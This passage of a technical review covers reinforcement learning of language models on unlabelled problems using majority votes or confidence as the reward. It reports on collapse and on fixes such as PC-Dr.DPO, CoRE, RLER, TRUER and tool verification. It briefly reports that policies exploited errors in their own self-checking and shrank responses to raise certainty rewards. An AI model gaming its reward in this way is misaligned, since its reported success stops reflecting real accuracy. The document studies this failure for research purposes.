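In Yang and colleagues' results, the benefit of voting shrinks as questions get harder. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on each benchmark's own questions, using either votes or the correct answers. The last column gives the gain from votes as a share of the gain from correct answers.

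| Benchmark | Before training | Votes | Answer key | Share of the key's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 67% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% | 39% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% | 26% |

Memorization may explain part of this pattern. The runs with the answer key were trained on the same answers they were tested on, and 30 answers are easier to memorize than 500. However, Shafayat and colleagues also saw collapse earlier on DAPO than on the easier MATH problems, and training on only the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse.

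Whether training on agreement fails also depends on the model's earlier training. Rahman and colleagues trained several models on 1,024 problems, using majority votes as the reward. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained on a large amount of additional mathematics, improved without later failing, and it did so in both mathematics and science. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models collapsed in science, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse in mathematics even as its vote reward rose.

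The Llama result contrasts with the large gain Wang and colleagues reported from training the same model on MATH-500 itself. Both used the same method and subject, so the outcome evidently depends on the choice of problems or details of the training.

How well a model's reasoning supported its final answers predicted its improvement better than how varied its answers were at the start. Rahman and colleagues, who call this support reasoning faithfulness, trained Llama and Qwen on eight mathematics problems with the answer key. Llama's responses were more varied at first, but it improved less on new problems. Far fewer of its correct mathematics answers than Qwen's followed from the reasoning before them, as judged by OpenAI's o3.

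They then tried to change this property before reinforcement learning by training Llama-3.2-3B-Base further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuning it on about 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. Training on votes then produced clear gains, but it produced none when the fine-tuning examples contained only the final solutions, without the reasoning.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison between model families, because the starting model was the same. It doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness, though, because worked reasoning could also have taught the model new methods or raised its initial accuracy, and either would make its votes more reliable.

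He and colleagues also found large differences between models trained on DAPO. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, and Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, did not collapse, and more than 80% of its vote rewards remained correct throughout.

Larger models tended to fail sooner. Qwen3-4B collapsed before Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter model in another family collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. He and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to noisy rewards. Another possible explanation is that they need fewer steps to learn whatever the reward encourages. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend.

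### Code and rewards for confidence

Majority voting is hard to apply to programming because programs with very different text can do the same thing. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested four rewards based on the model's certainty about its own tokens in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* Their results don't show how voting would perform on code, but these rewards create a similar feedback loop because they also strengthen what the model already favours.

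In one experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was trained on 6,753 programming problems. With rewards from tests, its accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5 reached 15.4% at step 100. One of the four certainty rewards did better at first, peaking at 16.6% at step 30, but accuracy with all four then levelled off or declined. With the worst, it had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

Responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100, compared with about 5,300 when tests provided the reward. The early gains may have come partly from this shortening, since many of the original responses probably hit the 8,192-token limit before producing a program. Shorter responses would help until the model began to leave out reasoning it needed.

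This is the same model that stayed stable in He and colleagues' runs on mathematics. Both the subject and the reward were different, so we can't tell which caused the collapse. However, He and colleagues found that several certainty rewards failed faster than voting in mathematics. Rewarding the product of token probabilities favoured very short responses, and rewarding low entropy led to repetitive text. Voting on final answers doesn't directly reward very short or repetitive responses.

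Jin and colleagues also found that, after training, the model was more confident in both its correct and its incorrect programs. The gap in confidence between them had narrowed, so confidence was a less reliable sign of correctness.

Switching to rewards from tests repaired some of the damage, depending on the certainty reward and how long the model had trained on it. A model trained for 50 steps on one such reward, self-certainty, reached 15.1% after 40 more steps with tests, about the same as a model trained with tests from the start. After 105 steps on self-certainty, the same switch brought the model to only 12.0%. With token-level entropy, the corresponding figures were 15.1% and 14.8%, so most of that damage was reversible. Starting with a certainty reward never gave a clear advantage over using tests throughout.

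Training on the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench v5 itself led to a slower collapse. Responses became short at around step 70, and accuracy with self-certainty eventually fell from 16% to 10%. In He and colleagues' mathematics runs, training was safe with 128 problems but not with 512, and 279 falls between these sizes.

### Using collapse to choose a model

He et al. use this failure to test which models are worth training. They define the Model Collapse Step as the first step at which fewer than 1% of the vote rewards match those from the answer key. The match rate falls this low only when nearly every rollout either gives the majority answer and that answer is wrong, or gives the correct answer and gets no reward.

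Researchers measured the Model Collapse Step for seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, using settings that speed up collapse. Models that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary training with an answer key. The Model Collapse Step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1. Measuring it for all seven models took about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for training them with the answer key.

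The seven values fall into two groups. Three models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect one broad difference between stronger and weaker models, which a simpler test might also detect.

He et al. say the measure needs no answer key, but they define it by comparing rewards from the vote with rewards from the key. A developer without any correct answers could instead look for the point where the vote reward reaches 1, but a model that had learned to answer every question correctly would reach that point too.

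## Methods that try to keep agreement rewards reliable

Training on agreement can go wrong in three ways. The vote may pick a less likely answer by chance, the correct answer may disappear from the samples, or the model's most likely answer may be wrong. The last error is the hardest to fix because a confident model produces the same pattern of votes whether it is right or wrong.

### Smaller updates when the vote is split

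Wang and colleagues, who separated chance variation from wrong most-likely answers, designed a method called PC-Dr.DPO to limit the damage from chance. It uses direct preference optimization, so each update trains on pairs of rollouts, one that gives the winning answer and one that doesn't. For each pair, let ν measure how far the update has already moved the policy towards the winner, from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning no movement. The method weights the pairs for a prompt by

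weight ∝ ν^(1/β), with β = β₀ × (the winning answer's share of the samples)

A pair's push on the policy is proportional to 1 − ν, so pairs the policy already ranks correctly push it less. A split vote makes β small, which puts most of the weight on these correctly ranked pairs and shrinks the update. Suppose a prompt has two pairs, with ν equal to 0.5 and 0.8, and β₀ is 1. The weighted average push is 0.31 if the winning answer has 90% of the samples and 0.24 if it has 25%.

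This protective weighting has an effect only from the second gradient update on the same batch. Each round compares the policy with the version that generated the rollouts, so every ν starts at exactly 0.5 and the pairs get equal weights regardless of how split the vote was.

PC-Dr.DPO chooses the winning answer by adding up how much the previous update raised the probability of each rollout, rather than by counting votes. It also stores a prompt's rollouts once they all agree. If a later vote on that prompt gives a different answer, the model trains on the stored rollouts instead.

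Wang and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks and report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three other methods in 24 of 30 cases. All four methods collapsed in two of those 24 cases and four others were ties, so PC-Dr.DPO was strictly ahead in 18.

PC-Dr.DPO's largest leads were on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro. Plain voting cut Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy there from 39.5% to 10.9%, while PC-Dr.DPO raised it to 45.3%. PC-Dr.DPO improved all five models on this benchmark. With voting, two got worse and a third collapsed. We can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the weighting, because the method also replaces GRPO with preference pairs. Wang and colleagues tested the weighting separately only on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Holding β constant lowered its accuracy from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC, a difference of about three problems, and from 73.3% to 72.3% on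 MATH-500.

None of this helps when the most likely answer is wrong. An answer with a large majority still leads to full-sized updates whether or not it is right, and the store of unanimous rollouts preserves wrong answers as well as correct ones.

### Keeping rare answers among the samples

Exploration terms reward variety so that rare correct answers keep appearing in the samples. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) works out how strong such a term has to be.

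They model training on a single problem with n possible answers. In the simplest version, a rollout's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and an exploration term of strength c pulls all the answers towards equal probability. There are three regimes:

- If c is below 1/n, one answer always takes over.
- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), the answers always end up equally likely.
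- Between these values, the result depends on where training starts.

For ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. In the middle regime, if the leading answer has a share M below one half and the others are equal, exploration stops it from taking over when

c > n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M)

With ten answers, c must be above 0.18 when the leading answer has 20% of the samples, and above 0.27 when it has 40%. Exploration is therefore most effective early, before any answer has a large lead. Majority voting needs much stronger exploration. With ten answers and groups of 16, the thresholds are 0.36 and 0.77.

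Pulling towards equal probabilities also makes the model less accurate, so a more practical choice is a bonus for rare answers. If N of the G rollouts in a group give the same answer, each earns an extra −c log(N/G). The critical case is a group in which every rollout but one gives the leading answer. With 16 rollouts, the 15 in the majority each earn 1 + c log(16/15), and the odd one out earns c log 16. The odd one earns more if

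c > 1/log(G − 1)

which is 1/log 15, or about 0.37. Below this value, the leading answer keeps gaining.

The bonus has to be added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In this group, the vote rewards have a standard deviation of 0.24, so the division increases the gap between majority and minority from 1 to 4.13. A bonus added afterwards has to offset this larger gap, which requires a c of 1.53 once the model has nearly collapsed. If the model starts with varied answers, a c of about 0.94 to 1.07 is enough to prevent collapse, but that is still two to three times the original threshold. The same coefficient can work in one implementation and fail in another.

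Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 MATH-500 problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They used groups of eight, for which the threshold is 0.51, and chose problems so that half of the initial majorities were wrong. After 200 steps without a bonus, one answer made up at least 95% of the samples on 66% to 79% of the problems they counted. A bonus of 0.6 inside the reward reduced this to at most 2% of problems, but adding the same bonus after the division left it at 62% to 77%. The result held in every repeated run, which strongly supports the theory.

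The effect on accuracy was mixed:

| | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes alone | 48.1% | 56.1% |
| Votes with the bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% |

Before training, pass@1 was 35.4%, so the bonus removed nearly all of the gain from training on votes. It did preserve a better set of candidates than training without it. When a separate reward model picked the best of 32 samples, its choice was correct 56.9% of the time with the bonus, 52.6% without it and 60.3% with the untrained model. Anyone with a good way to choose among samples would therefore have done better not to train, at least on these problems.

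Exploration also can't correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that, in their single-problem model, any term that treats all answers alike leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. Such a term can keep a wrong answer from rising from 50% to 100%, but a correct answer in second place stays there.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes another method, TTRL-Guard, which Hwang and Hwang describe as intervening before correct answers disappear from the samples. The paper groups its results by what happened to each problem during training. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average change on problems the model learned was +0.91 with TTRL-Guard and +0.83 with plain voting. TTRL-Guard had a larger average loss than plain voting on degraded problems (−0.67 versus −0.57) but a smaller one on marginally degraded problems (−0.24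 versus −0.29). On problems that were always wrong, the change was zero for every method. These averages don't show how many problems fell into each group, and a method could help a great deal by moving problems from one group to another.

### Finding a correct minority without outside help

To overturn a wrong majority, a method needs some evidence besides the number of votes. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, look for it in the text of the rollouts and in the model's confidence. Their method works in three steps:

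1. It links every pair of rollouts that give the same answer. The link is stronger if their reasoning uses similar text and if the model gave high probabilities to the tokens in both.
2. It gives all 64 rollouts equal weight, then repeatedly shifts weight towards those with strong links to other heavily weighted rollouts, until one group holds all the weight.
3. That group's answer becomes the label. Rollouts that give it earn up to 1, depending on how similar their reasoning is to the group's, and all others earn 0.

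Suppose n correct rollouts compete with a larger group of m wrong ones, and that the average link has strength s among the correct rollouts and s′ among the wrong ones. The correct group wins if

s/s′ > (m − 1)/(n − 1)

With eight correct rollouts and 24 wrong ones, the correct group's links have to be 3.3 times as strong as the wrong group's. Similar wording alone can't achieve this, because in Mehrish and Vascon's settings it can only raise a link's strength from 0.55 to 1, a factor of 1.8.

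The difference has to come from confidence. If the model's average log-probability per token is δ higher in the correct rollouts than in the wrong ones, the required ratio is multiplied by e^(−δ/0.25). At the gap that Mehrish and Vascon measured, this factor is about 0.29, which lowers the required ratio from 3.3 to just under 1. Eight correct rollouts can then beat 24 wrong ones even if the reasoning is equally similar in both groups.

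CoRE can also replace a correct label with a wrong one. If the wrong rollouts are more confident by the same amount, eight of them can outweigh 24 correct ones. Higher confidence does not always indicate a correct answer. PaLM-540B, for instance, assigned about equal confidence to its correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school problems.

CoRE raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 points across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 20.4 for majority voting. Confidence-weighted voting without the graph raised it by about 20.5 points, and the graph without confidence raised it by about 19.5, so confidence and the graph seem to work better together.

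CoRE's average lead of 1.3 points over voting depends heavily on which benchmarks are counted. Mehrish and Vascon trained separately on all of MATH-500 and on the problems from each of its two hardest levels. CoRE led by an average of 2.7 points on those two subsets, but by only 0.6 on the four full benchmarks. On the full MATH-500, it trailed voting for six of the seven models. Its largest lead, 7.5 points, was on GPQA-Diamond with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but confidence-weighted voting scored 36.2% there, against CoRE's 28.7%. CoRE did learn faster, reaching voting's final accuracy in 54% to 70% fewer steps in three comparisons.

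Co-Reward compares answers across different wordings of the same question. In He and colleagues' formulation, a rollout receives 1 for matching the majority answer to the original question and another 1 for matching the majority answer to a rephrased version. This helps if the original wording caused the mistake. Suppose that 18 of 32 rollouts share a wrong answer, ten are correct and four give other answers, and that the majority answer to the rephrased question is correct. The 18 wrong rollouts and the ten correct ones then each receive 1, and GRPO gives each an advantage of +0.38. Training no longer favors the wrong answer over the correct one, but it doesn't favor the correct one either. If the same wrong answer is the majority on both versions, the rollouts that give it receive 2.

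In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Co-Reward did worse than plain voting in 23 of the 30 cases and better in two. They ran it only as a baseline and may not have tuned it as carefully as their own method. Still, these results show little sign that rephrasing corrects many wrong majorities.

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) combine the votes of several models in a method called RLER. Each model trains on its own subset of the questions but learns from all the models' rollouts. The label is the answer with the highest average vote share across the models. At the end, a standard technique merges the models into one.

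Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes. Suppose two models each give the correct answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time, but the wrong answer differs between them. The correct answer loses the vote within each model but wins the combined vote, with 40% against 25% for each wrong answer. If both models favour the same wrong answer, that answer still wins. The main experiment used two models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so they probably shared many mistakes at first.

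RLER also gives partial credit to answers outside the majority, in proportion to their average share. Tan and colleagues prove that when the majority answer is wrong and the correct answer is the second most common, rewards based on answer frequency are closer to the true rewards than those from a simple vote. Both kinds of reward are still higher for the wrong answer in that case.

After training on DAPO problems without labels, RLER averaged 37.5% on six mathematics benchmarks, up from 25.7% before training. Training with plain voting reached 33.0% and training with the answer key reached 38.9%, so RLER closed about three-quarters of the gap between them. On AIME 2024, however, RLER scored 23.3%, well below the 32.1% reached with the answer key. Each method used 16 rollouts per question, so the gain didn't come from extra samples. Removing the second model hurt RLER's performance more than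 removing any other part.

### Checking answers with code

These methods take all their evidence from models that may share a misconception. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from running code. For each rollout, a small model writes a Python program that carries out the rollout's calculation. If the program's result matches the rollout's answer, that rollout gets five votes instead of one. The rest of the training is the same as in TTRL.

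With a verifier of 1.5 billion parameters, the check was right about 73% to 75% of the time, and fewer than 40% of the rollouts that passed were correct. It can still improve the vote, because an even smaller share of all rollouts was correct. The error rates for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B imply that correct rollouts passed about half the time and wrong ones a little over a fifth of the time. With five votes for each pass, a correct rollout gets about 1.6 times as many votes as a wrong one on average. That would usually be enough for ten correct rollouts to beat 15 wrong ones, but not 18.

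Counting only the rollouts that passed verification worked less well than giving those rollouts extra votes, because it discarded many correct ones. When Liao and colleagues used a verifier with only 0.5 billion parameters, the labels were less stable than with plain voting.

The method beat TTRL in all 15 comparisons, across five models and three benchmarks, with an average gain per model of 1.5 to 2.9 points. The largest single gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% with TTRL to 20.8%, a difference of one or two problems. A verifier that only read the rollouts, without using code, reached 18.3%, about half of that gain.

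It can also use fewer tokens than voting. With 16 rollouts per question, the same model reached 20.0% on AIME 2024 with 60% fewer tokens, counting the verifier's, than TTRL used with 64 rollouts.

Running code catches arithmetic slips much more reliably than it catches a misread question, because a program that follows a rollout's reasoning can repeat its mistakes. If a rollout leaves the appetiser out of the restaurant bill, a program that faithfully translates its reasoning multiplies four main courses by 20 dollars, adds the tip and returns 96. The rollout passes, and so does every other rollout with the same omission.

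The check is stronger when it tests the answer against the problem. Liao and colleagues also used logic puzzles about two people who each either always tell the truth or always lie. The verifier turned each puzzle and proposed solution into logical constraints, and a solver tested whether the constraints were consistent. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5% with this check, while plain voting lowered it to 48.6%.

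### Training a corrector on other problems

Labels for some problems can help with training on problems that have none. In TRUER, Shen and colleagues use a small labelled set to train a corrector, a language model that reads a question and a solution and scores the solution from 0 to 9. The corrector's training gives extra weight to wrong majority answers and correct minority answers, the cases where majority voting fails. The corrector then stays fixed while the policy trains on unlabelled problems.

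For each new problem, the corrector reads one rollout that gives the most common answer. If it gives a score of 5 or more, that answer becomes the label. Otherwise, the corrector checks the second most common answer the same way. If it rejects both, every rollout gets a reward of zero and that vote provides no training signal. A correct answer in third place or lower therefore can't become the label, and one in second place can only if the corrector judges both answers correctly.

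Shen and colleagues applied both methods to the same 92,160 responses to MATH-500 problems. The corrector reduced rewards for wrong answers by 73% and total reward errors from 5,100 to 3,365, but it also withheld more rewards from correct answers. That is probably a good trade, since Tan and colleagues found in a controlled arithmetic experiment that, at the same overall error rate, rewarding wrong answers does more harm than failing to reward correct ones.

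TRUER did better than plain voting in all nine combinations of model, corrector and benchmark. The best-tested case is Qwen3-1.7B on AMC 2023, where Shen and colleagues ran each method three times. Accuracy averaged 55.4% when the rewards came from voting, 60.0% with TRUER and 64.7% with the answer key. Corrections seem most useful when voting does badly. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, for example, 75.7% of the rewards from voting were right, compared with 96.1% of those from TRUER.

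Much of the gain may come from using a larger model as the corrector. In the AMC experiment, the corrector had four billion parameters, more than twice as many as the policy. Replacing it with one the size of the policy reduced the gain over voting from 3.3 points to 1.0 in the matching run, and from 4.6 points to 1.3 on AIME 2024. The correctors also differed in how long they had trained, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

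Label quality also matters. Training the corrector reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 52% to 18%, measured on responses from a model trained with votes. On AIME 2024, using the smaller corrector without training gave lower accuracy than plain voting.

TRUER needs relatively few labels. One of the correctors for AMC 2023 learned from solutions to only 20 questions from the following year's competition. But those questions closely resembled the ones the policy trained on, and a corrector may be much less useful in a subject where nobody has labels. Running the corrector also adds about 24% to the time for each update on MATH-500, not counting the time needed to train it.

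### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

For some tasks, an answer can be checked directly, without a reference answer or other samples. In the Countdown task, a model combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. From 4, 6 and 25, for example, it can make 49 as 25 + 4 × 6. Checking an expression takes one calculation, even though finding it may take many attempts. Agreement is a poor guide here because several different expressions may be correct.

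He and colleagues tested self-verification by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 Countdown problems. The reward came from asking the model itself whether its expression was correct. Both models did much better with this reward than with a reward for confidence.

Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the policy began to exploit errors in its own checking. They then recovered and stayed right more than half the time, and the policy's true success rate rose throughout. This differs from the usual pattern with votes, in which accuracy falls and doesn't recover.

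The results depended on how well the model could follow the checking instructions. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B improved with only one of two checking prompts. The version trained to follow instructions improved with both, from above 60% to above 80%.

He and colleagues argue that external checks can remain reliable as a model changes, unlike rewards based on the model's own preferences. This is true of a program that evaluates the expression, but less clearly true of this experiment, because the model that did the checking was also changing. Countdown is also unusually easy to check. A model can verify that 25 + 4 × 6 equals 49 without understanding how anyone found the expression, but checking whether a restaurant bill includes the right items requires much of the same reasoning as calculating the bill.

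### What the methods need and how far the tests went

The methods that use outside information need labels, tools or a task with an easy check. The others mostly need extra computation.

| Method | What it needs besides votes | Problems in the largest training set described |
|---|---|---|
| PC-Dr.DPO | Storage for earlier rollouts | 1,351 |
| Bonus for rare answers | Nothing | 128 |
| CoRE | Token probabilities | 500 |
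| Co-Reward | Rephrased questions and answers to them | 1,351 |
| RLER | At least two models | More than 17,000 |
| Tool-verified TTRL | A model that writes code, and software to run it | 500 |
| TRUER | Some labelled problems and a trained corrector | 600 |
| Self-verification | A task that is easy to check | 4,000 |

Training with plain voting often avoids collapse on small training sets, as it did with 128 problems or fewer in He and colleagues' experiments. Liao and colleagues trained for 80 passes on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, and TTRL itself usually remains stable there. Their results therefore show that code improves the labels, but not that it prevents a collapse.

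Hwang and Hwang's bonus seems to prevent single answers from becoming dominant, rather than just delaying this. The share of problems with one dominant answer showed no steady rise from step 100 to step 200, never exceeding 6.5% and ending below 2%. But they trained on only 128 problems, so the experiment doesn't test whether the bonus would stop a model from learning to give the same answer to every question, a failure that occurs on larger sets.

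PC-Dr.DPO passed a harder test by improving all five models on the MMLU-Pro questions, where plain voting had failed for three. But its runs stopped after a fixed amount of training, and TRUER's lasted only 90 to 240 updates. In experiments by He et al., plain voting with the most stable settings lasted about 1,000 steps before collapsing, so a method that only doubled the time to failure could look completely stable in a short run.

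RLER has the strongest evidence of working at scale. Its accuracy remained stable when Tan and colleagues increased the unlabelled training data from 8,000 to 1,024,000 samples. Some narrowing still occurred in their main experiment, where correct answers disappeared from RLER's samples, but much less often than with plain voting. Pass@8 fell from 54.8% before training to 52.8% with RLER and 47.1% with plain voting, while training with the answer key raised it slightly, to 55.5%.
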